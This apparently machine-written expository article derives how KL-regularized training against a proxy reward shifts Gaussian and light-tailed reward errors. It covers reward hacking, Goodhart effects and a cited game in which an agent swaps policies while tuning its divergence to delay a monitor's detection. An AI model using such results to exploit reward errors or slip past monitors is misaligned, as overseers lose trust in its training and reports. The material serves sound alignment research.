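# Gaussian and other very light-tailed reward errors under KL-regularized optimization

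## Proxy rewards, errors and the KL penalty

KL-regularized optimization is a common way to train an AI system, usually a language model, to score well on some measure of quality while staying close to the model it started from. The measure is almost never the same as the quality the designers care about. An output can score high because it is good or because the measure overrates it, and training makes both kinds more likely. How much true quality improves depends on the distribution of the measure's errors, especially on how often very large errors occur. If the errors are independent of true quality and are Gaussian, or have tails that fall off faster than any exponential, quality rises along with the score. If large errors are common enough, the score can rise without limit while quality stays at its starting level.

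### A score made of value and error

A language model defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, called its policy in reinforcement learning. Developers would like to train the policy on the true value of its outputs, but this is expensive to observe. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) gives the example of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note. Developers therefore train on a cheaper proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model, a second network fitted to people's choices between pairs of outputs. Other proxies include language models acting as judges and automated benchmarks.

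Write V for the true value of an output, U for its score, the proxy reward, and X for the difference between them. Then

$$U = V + X.$$

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) set up the problem this way in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The equation alone does not constrain V or U, because X is defined as whatever makes it true. Any result therefore depends on assumptions about how V and X behave as random variables. For a fixed prompt and output, V, X and U are just numbers. They become random when the prompt is fixed but the output is drawn from the reference policy, which is the starting model.

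Whether the error is Gaussian therefore depends on the reference policy as much as on the reward model. The error distribution describes how often the reference policy writes text that the reward model misjudges by a given amount, so the same reward model can have a different error distribution under a different reference policy. Kwa and colleagues found a similar effect in one reward model's raw scores, which looked roughly normal on text from a chat model but had a heavier tail than a normal distribution on random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

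### The penalized objective and its solution

If training maximizes U alone, the policy may come to exploit the reward model's errors, which is the reason that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for adding a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from the reference policy π₀:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

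The KL divergence, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A policy that drops outputs holding half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the probability of the rest has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A policy that keeps only outputs holding a thousandth of the probability, and multiplies their probability by 1,000, has a divergence of about 6.9 nats. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an output that the reference policy never produces. For text, the log-ratio of a whole output is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so training code can estimate the divergence from samples.

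The objective is to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the penalty coefficient β > 0 sets the price of a nat in units of reward. A small β means strong optimization. The maximizer has a closed form, and the proof takes only a few lines. Define

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{U(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{U/\beta}\right],$$

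and assume that Z is finite. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substitute this for U in the objective, and the terms in π₀ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum. To get π_β, we multiply each output's probability under the reference policy by exp(U/β), then rescale the results to sum to one. This is called exponential tilting. If one output scores d higher than another, tilting multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(d/β).

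The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it from the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics to control theory, where Todorov and Kappen arrived at it independently in the 2000s, and then to fine-tuning, where researchers largely rediscovered it. Capping the KL divergence instead of fixing β gives the same family of solutions, with β set so that the divergence equals the cap.

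A stylized case from Dandapanthula and colleagues shows that tilting can produce mostly bad outputs even when the judge's average error is small. Good outputs have true value 0 and proxy reward 0. Bad ones have true value −1, but the judge gives them a positive score, say 1. If the starting model writes a bad output once in a thousand times, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004, and it would probably pass a routine check on ordinary samples. At β = 0.1, though, tilting multiplies the odds of a bad output by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the optimal policy writes bad outputs 96 percent of the time. This happens because the errors fall on exactly the bad outputs, a pattern excluded by the assumption that X is independent of V. It doesn't require an extreme tail, since the error here is bounded.

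### The exact optimum and what training reaches

These results describe the best of all possible policies, but real training adjusts a network's parameters in noisy steps and stops after a while. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore call the tilt a "simplifying assumption" about what training produces. The last equation above, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states as a lemma, shows that a trained policy's shortfall in the objective equals β times the KL divergence from that policy to the optimum. When β is small, a small shortfall allows a large divergence. With β = 0.05, a policy whose objective is within 0.1 reward units of the maximum can still be 2 nats away from π_β.

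Training code may also not optimize the stated objective. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so the code estimates the KL divergence from samples, and an accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee an accurate gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined four common arrangements and found that only one, subtracting the sampled log-ratio from the reward, gives the right gradient on average. If the code puts the same log-ratio in the loss function instead, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect, whatever β is. The version in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, is also biased, though Shah and colleagues' runs with it were stable. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, had already found the same kind of fault in several implementations.

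According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the published recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 omit the KL penalty, while the one for Kimi K2 keeps it. Without the penalty (β = 0), the tilt no longer describes the target. The exact optimum then puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest proxy reward, and a model falls short of it only because training is limited. The tilt is best read as a benchmark for regularized training, and some training runs match it more closely than others.

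### Moment generating functions and tails

The derivation assumed that Z is finite. Whether it is depends on how fast the probability of large rewards falls, which we can study with the moment generating function. For a random variable X, this is the average E[exp(λX)] as a function of λ. Z is the moment generating function of U under the reference policy, evaluated at the tilt strength λ = 1/β.

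Its logarithm is more convenient to work with:

$$K_U(\lambda) = \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda U}\right].$$

Where this function is finite around λ, its slope is the mean proxy reward of the tilted policy, and the KL divergence produced by the tilt is λK′(λ) − K(λ). Dymetman derives both facts. The function is also convex, so its slope never decreases and tilting harder never lowers the mean proxy reward, though it may lower the mean of V. If V and X are independent, the average of exp(λV)·exp(λX) is the product of the two averages, so the logarithms add and K_U = K_V + K_X.

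Negative values of X contribute at most 1 to E[exp(λX)] when λ is positive, so only the upper tail can make it infinite. For an X that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda X}\right] = 1 + \lambda \int_0^\infty e^{\lambda t}\, P(X > t)\, dt.$$

Inside the integral a growing exponential multiplies a shrinking probability. If the probability shrinks faster than every exponential, the integral converges for every λ. If it shrinks like exp(−ct), the integral converges only while λ is below c. The common distributions sort accordingly:

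| Upper tail | P(X > t) for large t | E[exp(λX)] is finite for | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-exponentially light | falls faster than exp(−ct) for every c | every λ > 0 | any bounded variable; Gaussian |
| Exponential | falls like exp(−ct) for one particular c | λ below c | exponential, gamma, Laplace |
| Heavier than exponential | falls more slowly than exp(−ct) for every c | no λ > 0 | lognormal, power laws |

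Papers classify tails in slightly different ways. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) defines a variable X as sub-Gaussian if log E[exp(λ(X − mean))] is at most λ²σ²/2 for all λ, which is the value for a Gaussian of variance σ². All such variables belong in the top row of the table. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a single index θ for tails no heavier than exp(−(t/k)^θ), where k is a scale. The sub-Gaussian case is θ = 2, while θ = 1 allows exponential tails and values below 1 allow heavier ones. Kwa and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" only for the bottom row, so they count exponential tails as light. This is harmless in much of their paper, but not in statements about β going to zero, because with an exponential tail the optimum ceases to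 exist before β reaches zero.

This sorting matters because the tail determines how much KL divergence a policy needs to reach high rewards. A policy that keeps only the outputs with U > t has a mean proxy reward above t, and its KL divergence is exactly −log P(U > t). For a Gaussian, that divergence grows like t², so the penalty eventually outgrows the reward and an optimum exists for every β > 0. The reward distribution at the optimum is again Gaussian, with a shifted mean. For an exponential tail with rate c, the divergence is about ct, so the penalty is about βct for a reward of t. If β is below the critical value 1/c, going further out always improves the objective and there is no optimum. For example, if the proxy reward is exponential with rate 2, its mean is 0.5 before optimization. The optimal policy raises the mean to 1 at β = 1, to 3 at β = 0.6 and to about 25 at β = 0.51, and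 at β = 0.5 no optimum exists. With a heavier tail, no β is large enough to produce an optimum, because the policy can raise its mean reward while moving very little probability. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily large mean at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They raise the probability of U > t to about m/t, which adds roughly m or more to the mean, while the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. If P(U > t) = 1/t³, for instance, giving rewards above a million a probability of one in 100,000 adds 15 to the mean, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats.

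Those conditions are about U, while assumptions usually concern V and X separately. If V and X are both super-exponentially light, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds E[exp(λU)] by the square root of E[exp(2λV)]·E[exp(2λX)], which is finite. This bound does not require independence, so the optimum exists even when value and error are dependent, although the dependence can make it a bad optimum.

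A language model with a cap on output length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards have a maximum and every tilt exists. Mroueh objects that assuming bounded rewards is unrealistic, since a reward model ends in a linear layer with no built-in maximum. Both points are right, but the practical result depends on the shape of the reward distribution over the range that optimization can reach. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well on that range. On a finite set, an optimum still exists when β is below the critical value, but it concentrates near the highest-scoring outputs in the whole set, which in practice is hardly better than having no optimum.

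### Notation

From here on, β always multiplies the KL divergence, λ = 1/β is the tilt strength, and an expectation without a subscript is over outputs of the reference policy. Other papers use different notation. Mroueh, like Dandapanthula and colleagues, writes the penalty as KL/β, so the tilt is exp(βU) and a large β means strong optimization, the opposite of the convention here. Zhang and colleagues use λ for the penalty coefficient, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses τ. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses η for the inverse of the penalty coefficient. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, β measures the noise in people's preference labels and is unrelated to the penalty. A symbol's role is usually clear from the exponent, where a penalty coefficient divides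 the reward and a tilt strength multiplies it.

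## How tilting shifts a Gaussian

Suppose a quantity G, such as the proxy reward or the error alone, is Gaussian under the reference policy with mean μ and variance σ². Tilting the policy by exp(G/β) keeps G Gaussian with the same variance and raises its mean by σ²/β. The tilted policy's KL divergence from the reference is σ²/(2β²), and no policy within that divergence has a higher mean of G.

### Completing the square

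Under the reference policy, the density of G at a value g is proportional to exp(−(g − μ)²/(2σ²)). Tilting multiplies it by exp(g/β), so the exponent becomes

$$-\frac{(g-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{g}{\beta}.$$

Write d = g − μ for the distance from the old mean, so that g/β = μ/β + d/β. The terms that contain d are

$$-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d}{\beta} = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(d^2 - \frac{2\sigma^2}{\beta}\, d\right).$$

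Adding and subtracting (σ²/β)² inside the bracket completes the square:

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(d - \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

The last term is the same for every output, as is μ/β, so both disappear when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The first term is the exponent of a Gaussian with variance σ², centered at d = σ²/β. Tilting therefore has the effect

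$$N(\mu,\ \sigma^2) \;\longrightarrow\; N\!\left(\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta},\ \sigma^2\right).$$

The two constants add up to the logarithm of the normalizer, log Z = μ/β + σ²/(2β²), which we need for the KL divergence.

The result also has a geometric explanation. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a downward parabola, and tilting adds a straight line of slope 1/β to it. This moves the peak but does not change the curvature, which determines the variance.

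### The KL cost and the square-root law

The log-ratio of the tilted policy to the reference policy is g/β − log Z. It depends on an output only through its value of G, so the KL divergence of the whole policy is the average of this expression over the tilted Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}\right) - \frac{\mu}{\beta} - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

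Halving β doubles the shift and quadruples its cost. To eliminate β, call the shift Δ. Then 1/β = Δ/σ², the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²), and solving for Δ gives the square-root law:

$$\Delta = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With σ = 1, β = 0.5 raises the mean of G by 2 and gives a KL divergence of 2 nats, while β = 0.1 raises the mean by 10 and gives 50 nats. The first nat raises the mean by 1.41, the second by 0.59, and the fiftieth by about 0.1.

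The penalty in the objective is β times the divergence, or σ²/(2β), which is half the gain. For σ = 1, the policy gains 2 with a penalty of 1 at β = 0.5, and gains 10 with a penalty of 5 at β = 0.1.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. The mean shifts by σ/β standard deviations, and the KL divergence is half the square of that number. If a developer multiplies every reward by 3 and leaves β unchanged, the KL divergence increases ninefold.

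This also matters when σ differs between prompts, because training normally uses one β for all of them. Suppose σ is 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half, and β = 1. The shifts are then 1 and 9, and the KL divergences are 0.5 and 4.5 nats, so the high-variance prompts account for 90 percent of both the total shift and the total divergence. The average shift is 5 and the average divergence is 2.5 nats. These averages still obey the square-root law if σ is replaced by its root mean square over prompts, which is √5 here.

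### How rare the shifted outputs are

After a tilt, half of the policy's outputs lie above the new mean. The table shows how often the reference policy produces outputs that high, for σ = 1.

| β | Shift in the mean | KL divergence (nats) | Reference outputs above the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
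| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ |

At β = 0.5, a few dozen draws from the reference policy could produce an output typical of the tilted policy. At β = 0.1, getting one would take about four million years at a billion draws per second.

The KL divergence gives a quick estimate of this rarity. Raginsky and Sason (2015), in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications*, give the standard tail bound for a Gaussian, in which the probability of exceeding the mean by t or more is at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)). When t is the shift Δ, the exponent is minus the KL divergence, so outputs at least as good as the tilted policy's average have a reference probability of at most exp(−KL). At 2 nats, the bound is 13.5 percent and the true probability is 2.3 percent. At 50 nats, the bound is too high by a factor of about 25, which is a small error for a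 probability of roughly 10⁻²³.

For any distribution that can be tilted, Gaussian or not, the probability that G reaches its tilted mean is at most exp(−KL), where KL is the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the original. To see this, let m be the mean of G after a tilt of strength λ, and let K_G(λ) = log E[exp(λG)]. Markov's inequality gives P(G ≥ m) ≤ E[exp(λ(G − m))] = exp(K_G(λ) − λm), and λm − K_G(λ) equals the KL divergence.

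The KL divergence also limits how quickly an observer can notice the change. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game in which an agent may replace the reference policy with a different one, and a monitor tests the outputs one by one for the switch. If the monitor's false-alarm probability is at most α, it needs at least log(1/α)/KL outputs on average, by a classical result in sequential testing. With α at one in a million, this bound is about 7 outputs for a shift of 2 nats. At 50 nats, a single output is almost always enough.

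The bottom rows of the table also assume that the reward distribution stays Gaussian far into the tail, which is hard to check. The highest of a million draws from a Gaussian usually lies about 5 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who samples a million outputs and finds that their rewards look Gaussian therefore has no evidence about the region beyond that, yet at β = 0.2 half of the tilted distribution lies there. For smaller β, the formula σ²/β extrapolates the Gaussian shape beyond the data.

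### Why the shift is linear

Completing the square works only for a Gaussian, but it is a special case of a rule that holds for every distribution with a finite moment generating function. With λ = 1/β, the tilted mean is

$$m(\lambda) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G\,e^{\lambda G}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda G}]}.$$

Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

$$m'(\lambda) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G^2 e^{\lambda G}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda G}]} - m(\lambda)^2.$$

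The first term is the average of G² under the tilted distribution, so the right-hand side is the variance of G under that distribution. The mean therefore changes with λ at a rate equal to this variance. For a Gaussian the variance is σ² at every λ, so the mean increases linearly, as μ + λσ². For other distributions the variance changes with λ, so the mean is not linear in λ.

The KL divergence, λm(λ) − K_G(λ), has derivative λm′(λ) with respect to λ, since the slope of K_G is m. A small increase in λ therefore raises the mean in proportion to m′ and the divergence in proportion to λm′, so the mean rises by 1/λ, or β, per nat of added divergence, whatever the distribution. At β = 0.5, a small increase in divergence raises the mean reward at a rate of 0.5 per nat, which equals the penalty per nat at the optimum. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that sweeping β traces the best available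 trade-off between reward and KL divergence. For a Gaussian reward, that frontier is the square-root curve.

Raginsky and Sason use the variance rule to prove Hoeffding's lemma, which implies that every bounded variable is sub-Gaussian. If G always lies between a and b, it still does after any tilt, so its tilted variance is at most (b − a)²/4. Integrating this bound twice in λ shows that log E[exp(λ(G − μ))] is at most λ²(b − a)²/8. G is therefore sub-Gaussian with σ = (b − a)/2, which is 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1.

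### The most that any policy can gain

If G is sub-Gaussian, the square-root law limits how much any method, including tilting, can raise the mean of G for a given KL divergence.

The proof starts from the identity that established the optimal policy, in which the penalized objective equals β log Z minus a KL divergence that is never negative. Dropping that divergence leaves an inequality that holds for every policy π. Take G as the reward and write t for 1/β, since the number is now free and has nothing to do with the penalty used in training. If K is the KL divergence of π from the reference policy, then

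$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{t(G-\mu)}\right] \qquad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

This is the entropy inequality, also known as the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. If G is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ², the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The left side does not involve t, so we can pick the t that makes the right side smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is the bound:

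$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

For example, with σ = 1 and K = 2, t = 1 and t = 4 both give a ceiling of 2.5, while t = 2 gives the lowest ceiling, 2. The Gaussian tilt at β = 0.5 reaches that gain with 2 nats. It is the only policy that does, because the dropped KL divergence is zero only for the tilted policy. By the same argument applied to −G, no policy can lower the mean by more than σ√(2K).

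For a score with a limited range, the bound on its average increase is informative only at small KL divergences. The average of a score between 0 and 1 can rise by at most 0.1 at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats the bound is 1, which the score's range already guarantees.

Mroueh derived this bound for aligned language models in 2024, assuming rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the reference policy. He averages the inequality over prompts before choosing t, so the bound applies to a policy's average gain and average divergence. Since the proof doesn't depend on the training method, he concludes that a better algorithm cannot exceed the bound. Exceeding it would require a reference policy whose rewards have a fatter upper tail. Earlier experiments had found that proxy reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, and Mroueh attributes this growth to the tails of the reward, regardless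 of the optimizer. The short proof used here is given by Aouad and colleagues. They trace the square-root dependence to 2016 work by Russo and Zou on the bias that arises when analysts choose which results to report after seeing the data.

Mroueh's introduction also states that the bound "can not be met", which is too strong. The claim rests on a second theorem, which uses the tails of both the optimized and reference policies and replaces the KL divergence with the related Rényi divergence. The resulting bound can be lower for some policies, but for a Gaussian that shifts without changing its variance, it equals the first bound, and the tilt attains it.

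The converse also holds. If no policy at any divergence K can raise the mean of G by more than σ√(2K), then the upper tail of G must be sub-Gaussian. When the tilts exist, the logarithm of E[exp(λ(G − μ))] equals λ times the tilted policy's gain in the mean of G, minus its divergence K. By assumption, this is at most λσ√(2K) − K. The maximum of that expression over K is λ²σ²/2, which gives the sub-Gaussian condition. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) credits Bobkov and Götze with the first proof of a more general equivalence between Gaussian concentration and square-root bounds of this type.

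Harris and colleagues use the bound to help choose β. Subtracting the penalty βK from both sides shows that no policy can improve the penalized objective by more than σ²/(2β), the maximum of σ√(2K) − βK over K. The maximum occurs at K = σ²/(2β²), in agreement with the Gaussian tilt. In their game, the agent's goal is to maximize reward per nat, because greater divergence leads to earlier detection, and the reference policy's average reward μ is negative. The best β is then at most σ²/(2|μ|), with equality when the reward is Gaussian. With μ = −1 and σ = 1, a Gaussian reward gives β = 0.5, and a divergence of 2 nats raises the average reward from −1 to 1.

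The ceiling applies to any sub-Gaussian quantity, including ones that the optimizer never sees. If true value has a standard deviation of 1 and is Gaussian under the reference policy, then 2 nats of optimization against any proxy can change its mean by at most 2 in either direction. Aouad and colleagues prove a second ceiling on true value that comes from the training data. In their model the possible responses have independent Gaussian values, a given prompt admits a fraction p of them, and the developer knows about the values only through M pairwise comparisons. These comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy has no information about the rest. Repeating the minimization over t with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K gives

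$$\text{gain in true value} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second term is 8.7 nats, and a larger KL divergence does not raise the ceiling further.

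## How the proxy gain divides between true value and error

Suppose that true value V and error X are independent and Gaussian under the reference policy, with variances σ_V² and σ_X². Tilting on their sum, the proxy reward U, raises the mean of V by σ_V²/β and the mean of X by σ_X²/β. The real share, meaning the part of the proxy gain that is a gain in true value, is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}.$$

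This ratio is the reliability of the proxy. It doesn't contain β, so stronger optimization raises value and error in the same proportion.

### Why the tilt splits in two

The tilt's weight on each output is a product of one factor for value and one for error:

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}.$$

Because V and X are independent, their joint density under the reference policy is also a product, p_V(v)·p_X(x). After tilting and rescaling, the joint density is

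$$\frac{p_V(v)\,e^{v/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{V/\beta}]} \cdot \frac{p_X(x)\,e^{x/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{X/\beta}]}.$$

The first factor contains only v and the second only x. V and X therefore stay independent, and each has the distribution it would have if we had tilted on it alone. Applying the single-Gaussian shift to each factor gives the gains in V and X.

The proxy gain divides between true value and error in proportion to their variances, so an error with half the standard deviation of true value takes a fifth of the gain. At a fixed β, the error does not reduce the gain in true value, which is σ_V²/β regardless of σ_X. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same split as optimization power dividing between value and noise, which could wrongly suggest that the error uses up optimization that would otherwise have gone to true value.

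The factorization holds whenever the error is independent of V and the averages are finite, even if the error is not Gaussian. Tilting on U then gives V exactly the distribution that tilting on V itself would give. This qualifies a claim in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares a policy optimized for the proxy with one optimized for the true reward at the same β, and reports that the shortfall in true reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. Its exact formula for the shortfall is a covariance. If the error is independent of the true reward, that covariance is zero however large the error is, so the exponential growth requires dependence between the two.

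When V and X are independent, tilting raises the mean of each with 1/β at a rate equal to its current variance, so the real share of the proxy gain starts at the reliability when optimization is weak. If both are Gaussian, tilting doesn't change their variances, so the share stays constant. True value then rises without limit as β goes to zero, a special case of the theorem that Kwa and colleagues prove for light-tailed independent errors.

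### Equal β and equal KL divergence

Although an independent error takes nothing from the true gain at a fixed β, it does have a cost. The KL divergence of two independent parts is the sum of their divergences, so the tilted policy is at

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{2\beta^2} + \frac{\sigma_X^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

A perfect proxy (X = 0) would achieve the same true gain with only the first term. The second term comes from shifting the error.

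Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, derive the second term differently, by comparing a policy tilted on a true reward with one tilted on an approximation to it. When the two rewards are jointly Gaussian, the KL divergence between the policies, in either direction, is half the variance of the difference between the rewards. Their result is for β = 1, and dividing both rewards by β gives σ_X²/(2β²).

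β times this divergence, or σ_X²/(2β), is also the policy's loss in the penalized objective when true value replaces the proxy reward. For errors of any shape, Dandapanthula and colleagues bound this loss by the error variance over 2β, multiplied by a coverage factor. The factor is large if optimization can make some outputs much more probable than they were in the distribution used to measure the variance. For independent Gaussian error, the loss is exactly σ_X²/(2β), without the coverage factor, because tilting doesn't change the error's variance.

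A developer with a fixed KL budget faces a different comparison. At a divergence of K, the tilt strength 1/β is √(2K) divided by the standard deviation of U, and multiplying by σ_V² gives

$$\text{gain in } V = \frac{\sigma_V^2\sqrt{2K}}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}} = \sqrt{\rho}\;\sigma_V\sqrt{2K}.$$

The last factor, σ_V√(2K), is the largest true gain any policy can achieve within K nats, and optimizing a perfect proxy achieves it. An independent Gaussian error multiplies this gain by √ρ, so reaching a given true gain takes 1/ρ times as many nats as with a perfect proxy.

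The table works out both comparisons at β = 1, first for a good proxy and then with the two standard deviations swapped.

| At β = 1 | σ_V = 2, σ_X = 1 | σ_V = 1, σ_X = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gain in proxy reward | 5 | 5 |
| Gain in true value | 4 | 1 |
| Gain in error | 1 | 4 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| KL divergence of a perfect proxy at β = 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| True gain of a perfect proxy at 2.5 nats | 4.47 | 2.24 |

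The two proxies produce the same proxy gain and the same KL divergence at every β. So a developer who monitors only those two numbers during training cannot tell whether 80 percent or 20 percent of the gain is true value.

In the swapped case, true value rises while the penalized objective gets worse. True value gains 1, but a penalty of one reward unit per nat subtracts 2.5, leaving a net score of −1.5, compared with 0 for the untrained reference policy. When training and scoring use the same β, this happens whenever the reliability is below one half. Weaker optimization avoids it. Training at β = 5 raises true value by 0.2 at a divergence of 0.1 nats, a net gain of 0.1 under the original penalty of one unit per nat. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat the divergence as a stand-in for lost general capabilities, in which case the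 divergence due to error is a real loss. If β only sets the strength of training, the rise in true value matters instead.

Averaging several reward models increases the true gain at a fixed KL divergence, but not at a fixed β. Suppose a developer averages four models with independent errors, each with σ_X = 2, while σ_V = 1. Averaging reduces the error variance from 4 to 1, which raises the reliability from 0.2 to 0.5. At β = 1 the true gain is still 1, but the KL divergence falls from 2.5 nats to 1. At a fixed 2.5 nats, the true gain rises from 1 to 1.58. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove for bounded rewards that, as more models are averaged, the optimized policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward, provided the models' errors average out to zero. Models fine-tuned from the same base often share errors, which averaging does not remove. If half of the error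 variance in this example is common to all the models, the reliability cannot exceed one third, however many models are averaged.

### What a high score predicts

So far the argument has been about the average over a whole policy. A parallel result concerns single outputs: if an output has a given score, how good should we expect it to be? Gao and colleagues answer this in a lemma. For a Gaussian V and an independent X,

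$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \rho\,\bigl(u - \mathbb{E}[U]\bigr) + \varepsilon.$$

By the lemma, ε is zero if X is Gaussian, and if X always lies within δ of its mean, ε becomes negligible compared with the variance of X as δ shrinks. In the first example above, an output that scores 5 above average has an expected true value 4 above average, or 1 above average if the standard deviations are swapped.

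The effect is a form of regression to the mean, and Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy of Goodhart's law calls it regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the regressional form, optimizing the measure still increases the true value, but by less than the measure increases.

For a Gaussian error, let W = V − ρU. The covariance of W and U is σ_V² − ρ(σ_V² + σ_X²), which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the expected value of W doesn't depend on U. Since V = W + ρU, the expected value of V given U = u rises with u at the constant slope ρ.

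Suppose the error X is small and bounded, and both V and X have mean zero. Among outputs with score u, the error x has density proportional to p_V(u − x)·p_X(x). Over the narrow range of possible errors, p_V is nearly linear. When u is above zero, p_V is higher at lower values of V, which correspond to larger errors, so the mean error rises to about σ_X²u/σ_V². The mean true value is therefore about u(1 − σ_X²/σ_V²), which equals ρu to first order in σ_X².

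That calculation holds u fixed while the error shrinks, so it is more accurate for moderate scores than for extreme ones. For example, if σ_V = 1 and the error is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the expected true value at u = 2 is 1.62, close to the linear formula's 1.6. At u = 10 the formula gives 8, but the expected true value is 9.5 because the error cannot contribute more than 0.5.

Gaussian errors have no such cap, and error always contributes part of the gain because small errors are common. In the first example, the density of outputs with value v and error x, measured from their means, is proportional to exp(−v²/8 − x²/2). For outputs that score 5 above average, the exponent is −3.1 if all 5 comes from value and −3.9 if value and error contribute 2.5 each. The most probable combination is 4 from value and 1 from error, with an exponent of −2.5, which makes it nearly twice as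 common as the all-value combination.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain the same result with a plot of outputs that has U on the horizontal axis and V on the vertical axis. The lines of equal density are ellipses. The expected value of V for a given U follows the line through the leftmost and rightmost points of the ellipses, where their edges are vertical. This line is shallower than the ellipses' long axis. It passes through those points because the outputs with a given score lie on a vertical line, and V is Gaussian along that line, with its mean at the point of highest density. That point is where the vertical line touches an ellipse without crossing it.

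The gap between the lines is easiest to see with both axes measured in standard deviations. The long axis is then the 45-degree line, while the line of expected values has a slope equal to the correlation between V and U, which is √ρ when the error is independent. An output 3 standard deviations above average in score is on average 2.7 standard deviations above average in value when ρ = 0.8, and 1.3 when ρ = 0.2. But the line of expected values is straight, so each extra unit of score still adds the same expected amount of value. Thomas and Kwa conclude that the proxy is "inefficient, but it's not doomed."

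### Methods that select on the score alone

Since the expected value is linear in the score, the real share does not depend on how a developer optimizes. Call a method selection on U alone if the factor by which it changes an output's probability depends only on the output's score. Such a method changes how often each score occurs, but among outputs with the same score it leaves the relative probabilities as they were. The average true value at each score therefore stays the same, and averaging the lemma over the new distribution of scores gives

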